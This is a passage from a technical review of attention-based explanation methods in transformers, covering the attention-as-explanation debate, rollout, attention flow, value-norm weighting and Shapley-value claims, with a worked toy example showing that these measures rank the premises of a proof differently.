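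The comparison favors gradients in one respect, because gradients have a sign and attention weights don't. Suppose a model rates a review as positive despite attending heavily to "The plot is dull." Erasing that sentence makes the positive rating harder to reverse, so erasing sentences in order of attention weight adds a step that doesn't help change the rating, even if the model did take the sentence into account. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they measure importance only for the class the model chose.

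Serrano and Smith's results also support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about encoders mixing information between words. Without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. With encoders that mix only neighboring words, decisions changed after fewer erasures than with recurrent encoders, which can spread information across the whole text. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

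### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but object to the alternative attention weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model could produce the replacements.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention matters for these tasks at all by retraining the BiLSTM with equal weights on all words. The F1 score hardly changed on AG News, from 0.964 to 0.960, but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped AG News and another news dataset from the later experiments, reasoning that attention can't explain a model's predictions on a task if the model doesn't need attention for it.

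Next, they trained an adversary, a second model that had to match the first model's predictions on the whole dataset while making its attention as different as possible. This worked fairly well. On IMDb, an adversary scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between their attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But for the same distance, the adversary's predictions changed more than those in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. In one review where that search put all the weight on a single token, the adversary gave several tokens weights above 0.1.

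The objection only partly succeeds, because training can produce quite different weights, though not the most extreme ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

Another limitation of the adversary experiment is that the adversary is a different model, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One model might infer that Rex barks from P1 and P3 while another matches "bark" to "bark", and we would expect their attention to differ. A second model with different attention weights therefore isn't evidence that the first model's weights are misleading. Jain and Wallace's experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the attention weights.

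Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that sees each word without its context, keeping its attention weights fixed. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The original weights also did better than the adversary's on the diabetes and SST (film review sentences) tasks, but the two did equally well on a task about types of anemia. The original weights evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task. As with MechanisticProbe, that doesn't establish that the original model's prediction depended on those words.

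### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation makes sense to people as a reason for the decision, whether or not the model worked that way. A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, which is what Jain and Wallace were asking about. If researchers want only plausibility, the existence of alternative weights does not count against attention weights as an explanation, and the right test is to ask people whether the explanation makes sense to them.

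The claim that a model used P1 and P3 is also a claim about faithfulness, and the plausibility of an explanation is especially weak evidence for it. A reader who knows the correct proof will find a tree built from P1 and P3 convincing, even if the model attended to both sentences and then answered from its knowledge of dogs.

### Why a transformer's weights are not unique

The 2019 experiments found alternative attention weights by searching for them. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such weights exist in transformers whenever the input is long enough.

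Take one head at one position that reads $n$ tokens, with value vectors of $d$ numbers each. As before, $f(x_j)$ is what the head can contribute from token $j$. Suppose we change each weight $a_j$ by some amount $\delta_j$. The head's output stays exactly the same, and the weights still sum to one, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j f(x_j) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition amounts to at most $d$ independent equations, because the output projection cannot add dimensions to the value vectors. The second adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, that leaves at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. For a prompt of 600 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, there are at least 471. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights and leaves the input to every later layer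 exactly the same.

A tiny case shows what this could mean for premises. Treat P1, P2 and P3 as single tokens, and let their value vectors be the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. There is one free direction, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and moving along it gives:

| Weight on P1 | Weight on P2 | Weight on P3 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

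(A softmax weight can approach zero but never reach it.) The second row fits the correct proof tree, while the third puts all the weight on the distractor. Swapping one row for the other would not change anything the model computes after this head.

The proof has less force in some of the cases that matter for premises:

- The Rex prompt has only about 20 tokens, so the formula guarantees no free directions for a head with value vectors of 128 numbers. Because of the causal mask, $n$ also counts only the tokens that a position may read, so early positions in a long prompt are exempt too.
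- Weights near zero leave little room to move. If the weights in the example were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight on P1 could only vary between 0.97 and 0.985. Brunner and colleagues note that a head with all its weight on one token may have no alternative at all, and a sharply focused head is the kind that people are most likely to cite as evidence.
- Much of the freedom is within sentences. If the 600 tokens form 24 premises and a question, at most 24 independent directions change how much weight each sentence gets in total. At least 447 only move weight between tokens of the same sentence.

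One reply is that the model computed only one of these sets of weights, and researchers can read that set directly instead of inferring it from the head's output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) gives a formal version of this reply, pointing out that Brunner and colleagues ignored the key vectors, which restrict the weights a head can produce. If queries and value vectors both have 128 numbers, a small change to the query will generally change the head's output, so the model usually couldn't reach a nearby set of weights with the same output by adjusting its query. The paper still describes long inputs as a problem and proposes heads with larger value vectors.

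The reply is correct about what the head copied, but it doesn't justify inferring from the weights which premises the model used. Suppose the model computed the weights 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Deleting P2 and rescaling the others gives 0.50 on P1 and 0.50 on P3, and the output is still 2. Deleting P1 instead changes the output to about 2.33. So although the recorded weights are accurate, deleting P2, which gets the most attention, doesn't change this head's output, while deleting P1, which gets half as much, does.

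Another response is to remove the ambiguity. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output and call the rest "effective attention". In BERT, an early transformer with value vectors of 64 numbers, effective and raw attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less correlated as texts get longer. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes "efficient" weights that are unique and still form a probability distribution. Unique weights can still be unfaithful, since the weight on P2 could be large even when deleting P2 has no effect.

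### What carries over to proof trees

The argument about mixing is the one that applies best to transformers. In the 2019 classifiers, attention was less informative when a recurrent encoder had already mixed information between words. A transformer's attention layers also mix information between positions, so from the second layer on, a head that attends to P3's position may be copying information from P1. Brunner and colleagues also studied how much of the original token's information remains at its position.

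Individual weights are also harder to interpret in a transformer. In Jain and Wallace's models, the classifier received the text only as one weighted average, so each weight was a word's share of that average. In LLaMA, a premise can reach the answer through many heads in 32 layers, so no single weight has that meaning. Trained adversaries also exist outside recurrent networks. Pruthi and colleagues (2019), whom Brunner and colleagues cite, manipulated self-attention models into producing different attention patterns with very little loss of accuracy.

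The equal-weights baseline is also useful for studying which premises a model uses, because there is little point in reading a proof tree from attention the model doesn't need. Hou and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving out the layers whose attention LLaMA didn't need.

The correlation and erasure results count against the assumption that the largest weights mark the most important inputs. Hsiao and Dutta's attention maps rely on this assumption, but MechanisticProbe does not, so the results are less relevant to it.

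The 2019 studies also do not address the structure of a proof. They rank words or sentences by importance, but a proof tree shows which premises the model combined and in what order. In the puzzle about Erin, all three premises are necessary, so even a perfect ranking of their importance could not show the order in which the model combined them. To test a claim about that order, researchers would have to intervene on the model's intermediate results.

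### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Chaszczewicz's review describes later work that questions the original tests. Neely and colleagues (2021) argue that agreement between measures is a poor test, because it assumes that one of them is nearly right. This is a good objection to using gradients as the standard. It is weaker against leave-one-out when the question is whether a model uses a premise, because that depends on what removing the premise does. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) claim that the earlier studies examined only one type of task, and that attention explains more in some others. Chaszczewicz cites a 2022 survey by Bibal and colleagues for the view that the debate was still open.

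Work from 2026 on generative language models mostly supports the critics. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes produce a word they were told not to use. In the cases where the word was most likely to appear, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model produced it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that doesn't directly indicate what information the model uses. But these figures are averages over heads, so, like Hou and colleagues' averages, they could conceal a difference in the few heads that matter.

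In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) cite Jain and Wallace when they reject attention alone as a measure of a token's influence. Their own method still traces attention back to the input, but combines it with the size of the value vectors, the sensitivity of the output, and the effect of masking each token. They report that this matches the relevant part of a text far better than attention rollout, one of the corrected measures. The comparison is hard to trust because the score they define for their method cannot exceed 1, yet they report values of up to 5.10.

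## The view that attention can be corrected: rollout, flow and value norms

Some researchers accept the criticisms of raw attention weights but think the faults are specific enough to correct. Raw weights are misleading in later layers because the vector at one position already holds information from many tokens. Attention rollout and attention flow correct for this by tracing attention back to the input tokens. Raw weights are also misleading in any layer when a large weight multiplies a very short vector, so value-norm weighting measures the length of the weighted vector instead.

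*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout and flow. In the small six-layer transformer Abnar and Zuidema studied, the raw weights above the third layer were nearly equal for every word. Their explanation is that the vectors at different positions may hold similar information by then. If so, the weights on those positions would be little evidence of which words mattered.

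### Attention rollout

Let $W_l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, with one row for each reading position. Rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers, but it first has to account for the residual connection, through which every position keeps its own vector. If $V_l$ contains the vectors that enter layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (W_l + I)\,V_l$$

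The identity matrix $I$ gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Every row of $W_l + I$ sums to 2, so they halve it:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

In this corrected matrix, half of what a position holds comes from its own vector in the layer below and half comes through attention. For a model with $L$ layers, rollout is the product

$$R = A_L\,A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The answer position's row of $R$ gives each input token a share, and the shares sum to one. One can compute that row alone by starting with a row vector that is 1 at the answer position and 0 elsewhere, then multiplying it by $A_L$, $A_{L-1}$, and so on down to $A_1$.

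A route from an input token to the answer position passes through one position in each layer. The rollout product multiplies the weights along each route and sums over all routes. P1's share therefore includes the route through "Rex" in the question, which the answer position's raw attention leaves out.

### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same matrices $A_l$ as a network with a node for every position at every level, from the input to the output of the last layer. An edge connects position $i$ at one level to position $j$ at the level below, and its capacity is the entry of $A_l$ for $i$ and $j$. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and the total entering each intermediate node must equal the total leaving it. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from the answer position at the top to that token at the bottom, which a maximum-flow algorithm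 computes separately for each input token.

A small network shows how rollout and flow differ. Ignoring residual shares, suppose the answer position gives a weight of 0.5 to a middle position, which gives 0.5 each to P1 and P3. Rollout treats the weights as proportions and multiplies them, so P1 and P3 each get 0.25. Flow treats them as capacities, and a route can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, so P1 and P3 each get 0.5. Each flow score uses the full capacity of the edge between the answer and middle positions, although the two flows could not pass through it at the same time.

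Flow scores therefore need not sum to one, and they can't be computed by adding up routes, because routes may share an edge. A token's flow is never smaller than its rollout share, since the proportions rollout uses themselves define a permissible flow. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the most that could reach the higher layers from a token. In their examples, flow spread the scores over a group of important tokens, while rollout concentrated them on fewer of those tokens.

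Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that computation grows as $d\,n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow. With 32 layers and 100 tokens, these expressions come to 320,000 and about 100 billion. They describe growth rather than actual running times. Doubling the length of the prompt multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. Flow is still manageable for short prompts. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, needed between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds per predicted token on a personal computer when GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is". They also suggest merging several tokens into one node, and each premise could be merged this way.

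### Does tracing attention back help?

Abnar and Zuidema trained their transformer to read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model had no causal mask, predicted from an added classification token, and was right 96% of the time. This task suits the purpose because we know which word determines the correct answer ("key"), and another noun ("cabinets") is a distractor.

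To measure importance, they blanked out each word in turn, replacing it with a token for an unknown word, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. This is a removal test for single tokens. They then compared the ranking it gave with the ranking by attention from the classification token, using Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

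| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, tracing attention back raises the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. With gradients as the standard, the correlation rises less, from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

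However, raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69, about as high as either corrected measure at any layer. This fits the diagnosis, because no mixing has happened yet and each weight still refers to one word. It also means that rollout and flow gained almost nothing on this task over raw first-layer attention. Reading only the first layer would probably fail on a logic puzzle, because the answer position there holds only its own token, perhaps a question mark, and no information about what the question asks. It could attend to nouns in general, which may be enough for predicting a verb's number, but not to the premises that this question needs.

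Individual examples show that both needed words and distractors can get high corrected scores. In "the article on … large systems", the model answered correctly, and both methods gave high scores to "article" and "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" reversed the prediction. In a sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and replacing it with a singular noun reversed the prediction. A faithful measure should find the word that the model relied on even when it is the wrong one, and both methods did so here.

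The improvement largely disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. At the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and they varied far more between sentences than between methods. The test used only 100 sentences and did not use blanking, so the low correlations may be partly due to the gradients. Still, the good results come from a small model trained for one task, and the first attempt to repeat them on a pretrained model failed.

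Metzger and colleagues studied an example closer to logic. They trained a transformer to find truth values that make a formula true, and gave it "b or (a and not a)". The part in parentheses is always false, so b must be true and the value of a doesn't matter. Flow gave the irrelevant part significantly less influence than b, whichever came first in the formula. This is the right result for a distractor, but it comes from one very short formula in two orders, and they didn't test whether altering the irrelevant part changed the model's output.

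Abnar and Zuidema warn that in language models with a causal mask, rollout and flow will favor early tokens, just as column sums do. Anyone applying the methods to such a model should first normalize for how much of the text each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues tried to do this for flow. They required that if every edge had the same capacity $c$, every token should get a score of $c$. For a token at position $m$, a predicted token at position $n$ and $N$ tokens in all, they divide the maximum flow by

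$$1 + (N - (n - m)) - m$$

But $m$ cancels out, leaving $1 + N - n$, which is the same for every input token, so the correction as printed can't change how the tokens rank. With equal capacities and at least two layers, the maximum flow between a token at $m$ and an answer position $r$ is $(r - m + 1)\,c$, so the divisor has to depend on $m$. In the paper's tests on GPT-2, the first token still had the highest flow.

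### Weighting by the length of what a head copies

Rollout and flow use only the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues stay within a single layer and measure the vector that each weight multiplies. Since a head adds $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to position $i$, they use the length of that vector in place of the weight:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

For a layer with several heads, they add the heads' vectors for token $j$ before taking the length:

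$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

If two heads copy opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors cancel in this sum, as they do in the model.

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. So when BERT gives the separator a large weight, that weight usually multiplies a short vector, and the head copies much less than the weight suggests. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens, so heavy attention to ordinary words doesn't usually go with short vectors. But their vector lengths still vary by about 22% around the average in a typical head, so weighting by length can change which word ranks first.

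BERT's vectors are also shorter for common words. The correlation between a vector's length and its word's frequency rank was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weights. If a newer language model behaved in the same way, value-norm weighting would count "All" less than "dogs" and "bark" in P3's score. This could help with the problem that led Hou and colleagues to average over a premise's tokens, since premises are most likely to share common words like "All".

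Kobayashi and colleagues also used the lengths to match words in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest length, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. They did this both for the English word the model was about to produce and for the one it had just received as input. The error rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

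| English word matched | Best layer, weights | Best layer, lengths | Average layer, weights | Average layer, lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to be produced | 47.7 | 41.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Just received | 29.8 | 25.0 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The lengths gave better results in every column. Their best error rate was 25.0, between the 28.4 and 21.0 of two dedicated alignment programs.

However, one needs the reference alignments to know which layer is best. Choosing the layer with the largest average length again gives an error rate of 25.0 for the word just received, but 83.0 for the word about to be produced. The test also measures only whether the scores recover the correct word pairs, not whether the translation would change without the German word. MechanisticProbe's labels have the same limitation.

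### What the corrections leave out

Rollout and flow both assume that the residual connection and attention contribute equally. This follows from treating what attention adds as $W_l V_l$, an average of the vectors in the residual stream. But a head copies $f(x_j)$, not $x_j$, and $f(x_j)$ may be much shorter or longer than $x_j$. If attention adds a vector one-tenth as long as the one already at a position, giving attention a share of one half greatly overstates how much it contributes.

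The error compounds over layers. With a residual share of 0.5, the residual connections alone keep 1.6% of a token at its own position after 6 layers and less than a billionth after 32. With a share of 0.9, they would keep 53% and 3.4%. The right share should also vary between layers and positions. When all the heads give nearly all their weight to an attention sink with a tiny value vector, they add almost nothing, yet rollout attributes nearly half of the position's content to the sink.

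In Abnar and Zuidema's table, first-layer rollout has a correlation of 0.32 with blanking, compared with 0.69 for raw attention, even though the two differ only by the fixed share that rollout adds for the residual connection. That share halves the classification token's weight on every other token and raises its weight on itself, so the order of the other tokens doesn't change. The drop in correlation must therefore come from the classification token moving up the ranking.

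Averaging over the heads is another simplification, and it can hide the few heads that matter, as it may have done in MechanisticProbe. Metzger and colleagues found an example in a version of RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The model gave "John is a good killer." a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label. The prediction depended on the emoji, but flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji a low score. When they computed the flow for each head separately, some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

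Rollout can trace a single head's attention only in part. Abnar and Zuidema suggest multiplying that head's weights in the layer of interest by an ordinary rollout of the layers below. The heads in those lower layers still have to be combined, because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before passing the result to the next layer.

Value-norm weighting avoids both of these problems but has others. It doesn't trace anything back through the layers, so it leaves the problem of mixing unsolved. A length also has no direction. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula that shows why this matters. If removing a sentence changes the final vector at the answer position by $\Delta z$, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" change by

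$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \; \lVert v \rVert \; \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the vector has to move for "yes" to gain on "no". Even a small change along $v$ can have a large effect on the answer, but a change at right angles to $v$ has no effect, whatever its size.

They removed sentences from yes-or-no reading questions and compared five open Llama and Qwen models with one another. For the median pair of models, the size of the change in one model explained 6.5% of the variance in the other's log-odds changes, while the change's alignment with $v$ explained 25.4%. Both figures come from comparisons between models, so they don't show how well either quantity predicts log-odds changes within one model, but they suggest that direction matters at least as much as size. The problem is harder in an early layer, because later layers transform the copied vector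 before it reaches the answer, so comparing it directly with $v$ may be misleading.

Ignoring direction can also overstate a premise's contribution when the premise has several tokens. Suppose a head copies a vector of length 3 from "dogs" in P3 and the opposite vector from "bark", also in P3. Adding the lengths gives P3 a score of 6, although together the two tokens contribute nothing. Adding the vectors for all of P3's tokens and then taking the length would solve this, as Kobayashi and colleagues do when they combine heads. Opposite vectors from different premises are less of a problem for a measure of premise use. If the vectors from P1 and P2 cancel, removing either premise leaves the other's vector uncancelled, so both premises matter to the result.

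None of these measures includes the feed-forward networks, and Metzger and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of flow. Leaving the networks out doesn't hide any routes, but a feed-forward network can change what a position holds after the information has arrived. It might combine "Rex is a dog" with "All dogs bark" to produce "Rex barks", or supply "dogs bark" from training and make P3 unnecessary. If the attention weights were the same in both cases, rollout and flow would be too, so they couldn't distinguish inference from recall.

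### Attention flow and Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to give flow a theoretical foundation. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among players who earn it together. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the payoff rises when they join the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. This division is the only one that meets a set of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff and equal amounts to players who always change it equally.

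A Shapley value with the model's output as the payoff would be useful when premises are redundant. If a prompt states P3 twice, deleting either copy alone may change nothing, in which case leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value would split the credit between them. One could also treat all the tokens of a premise as a single player. But computing the value exactly requires running the model on every subset of the players, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of players grows.

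Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention flow gives Shapley values with little computation, as long as the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They argue that raw weights, rollout and leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values. The choice of payoff limits this result, because total flow is a property of the attention weights. A token with no flow contributes nothing to the payoff, but removing it could still change the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also note that this payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct.

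Their proof also has a gap because it assumes that blocking one token never affects the flow through another in the same layer. Metzger and colleagues point out that two tokens can compete for capacity further along, as P1 and P3 do in the small network above. P1 adds 0.5 to the total if it joins first, but nothing if P3 has already filled the shared edge. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky try to avoid this by computing the flow only once, for the whole network. But a flow can reach the maximum of 0.5 by sending everything to P1, everything to P3, or some to each. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) objects that Shapley values are unique, so scores that depend on an arbitrary choice of flow can't be Shapley values.

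Abnar and Zuidema's original scores don't have this ambiguity. Each token's score is a separately computed maximum flow, and the size of a maximum flow is unique even when the flow can be routed in more than one way. Metzger and colleagues show that these separate flows are Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' flows, but they call the result trivial. Any set of scores would be Shapley values if the payoff were defined as their sum, including the raw attention weights that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out. The Shapley property therefore gives no reason to trust flow more than the other measures.

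### Adding gradients to the weights

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method, Generalized Attention Flow, changes attention flow in two ways. It makes the solution unique by adding a penalty to the maximum-flow problem:

$$-\mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

Here $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is the edge's capacity, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity, so there is exactly one best flow. In the small network, that flow divides equally between P1 and P3. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but they too define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, so this result again follows from the definition.

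The other change matters more for whether the scores are faithful. In place of the average attention weight, the method can use the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, or the weight multiplied by its gradient. It sets negative values to zero before averaging over the heads. Multiplying by the gradient answers several of the objections to the simpler measures. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's output $y$ with respect to what a head adds at position $i$, then

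$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \big(a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side depends on both the length and the direction of the copied vector. The gradient also reflects what the later layers, including their feed-forward networks, do with that vector. But the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a premise is a large one.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the method on BERT models that classify reviews and news articles. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, in steps from 10% to 90% of all tokens, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. A larger drop means the method had found tokens the model depended on.

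| Method | SST2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best other method tested | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

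Flow with weights multiplied by gradients did best on every dataset except Yelp, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suspect that slang and typing errors caused the exception. Its lead over the next-best method was large on IMDb but only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. Gradients alone did better than attention weights alone on four of the five datasets, so the gradients account for much of the improvement.

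Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema found in their verb-number model. Flow with ordinary attention weights did better than raw attention on four datasets, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht define its capacities without the residual share, so it isn't quite the original method. All of these models are bidirectional, and the task was to find influential words, not the premises of an inference.

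*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text. Its method, Grad-ELLM, scores a token in each layer by combining its value vector, the gradient of the next token's score and a modified attention weight. The modified weight is the match between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the input, because softmax weights are often concentrated on very few tokens. Since the heads themselves use the softmax weights, the scores don't measure exactly what the heads copied.

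Grad-ELLM and Generalized Attention Flow both set negative contributions to zero. If a model answers "yes" despite a premise that makes "no" more likely, that premise may get a score of zero. Yet the model uses the premise, because removing it would make "yes" more likely.

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama and Mistral models by randomly masking tokens according to their scores. They adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens, because a method with higher scores would otherwise keep more of the text and appear more accurate. Grad-ELLM did well when they removed the tokens it scored highly and measured how much the output changed. When they kept those tokens and removed the others, no method was consistently best. This second test is more like testing a proof tree, whose leaves should be enough to support the answer without the distractors.

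## A worked example in which four attention measures rank the premises differently

The faults of each measure are easier to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. The example below applies raw attention, value-norm weighting, rollout and flow to the Rex problem, and each measure ranks the premises in a different order. The numbers are invented for this purpose, so the example shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do in real models.

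### The toy model

In this example, each statement is a single token and a start token S comes first, so the prompt is S, P1, P2, P3, Q. Q is the question and also the position where the model gives its answer. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward networks.

These are the attention weights in layer 1, with one row for each reading position:

| Reading position | S | P1 | P2 | P3 | Q |
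|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

(The zeros below the diagonal stand for negligible weights.)

Most positions attend mainly to S, which acts as an attention sink. The exception is P3 ("All dogs bark"), which gives P1 ("Rex is a dog") a weight of 0.8. P3's vector therefore holds both premises when it enters layer 2. In layer 2 only Q's row matters, because the answer comes from Q.

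We assume that the answer depends only on P1 and P3, so altering either one changes it and altering P2 does not. Deleting P2 would spread its weight over the other positions, raising Q's layer-2 weight on P3 from 0.14 to 0.17. We assume that this does not change the answer either. A good measure should then rank P1 and P3 in the top two places.

### The four calculations

Raw attention is Q's row of weights in layer 2. Value-norm weighting multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies:

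| Position Q reads | Weight (raw attention) | Vector length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| P1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| P2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| P3 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The heavy weight on S is realistic. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gives its first token an average weight of 0.71.

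Rollout and flow both start by halving every weight and adding 0.5 to each position's weight on itself. Q's layer-2 weights on P1, P2 and P3 become 0.03, 0.09 and 0.07. In layer 1, P1 and P2 each keep 0.6 of their own content, while P3 keeps 0.55 and takes 0.4 from P1. Rollout multiplies the two numbers along a route, and flow takes the smaller one:

| Route | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Product (rollout) | Smaller (flow) |
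|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q to P1, through P1's position | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Q to P1, through P3's position | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| **P1, total** | | | **0.046** | **0.10** |
| **P2**, through its own position | 0.09 | 0.6 | **0.054** | **0.09** |
| **P3**, through its own position | 0.07 | 0.55 | **0.0385** | **0.07** |

Adding up the routes is safe for flow here because the two routes to P1 share no edge.

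The scores are on different scales, so only the orders are comparable:

| Measure | P1 | P2 | P3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 | P2, P3, P1 |
| Value-norm weighting | 0.03 | 0.036 | 0.28 | P3, P2, P1 |
| Rollout | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.0385 | P2, P1, P3 |
| Flow | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | P1, P2, P3 |

Three premises can be ranked in six orders, and the two that put the distractor last would be correct. Each of the four measures produces a different one of the other four orders.

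### The proof trees

Suppose a researcher knows that the proof has two leaves and takes the two highest-scoring premises. Raw attention and value-norm weighting then give this tree:

```
               Rex barks
              /         \
P2: All cats purr     P3: All dogs bark
```

Rollout and flow give another:

```
               Rex barks
              /         \
P1: Rex is a dog      P2: All cats purr
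```

Neither is a valid proof, and a researcher who trusted either one would conclude that the model had answered correctly by bad reasoning.

A threshold could be just as misleading. With value-norm weighting, P3's score is almost eight times the next highest, so a reasonable threshold might keep only P3. The tree would then have a single leaf, which would suggest that the model matched "bark" in the question to "bark" in the premise, even though, by stipulation, the model also needs P1.

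### Where the errors come from

Value-norm weighting goes wrong because it treats P3's position as if it held only P3. Its score of 0.28 for that position accurately measures how much Q copied from there, but much of what Q copied had come from P1 in layer 1. P1's own score omits this contribution and reflects only the direct route from P1 to Q, which hardly matters.

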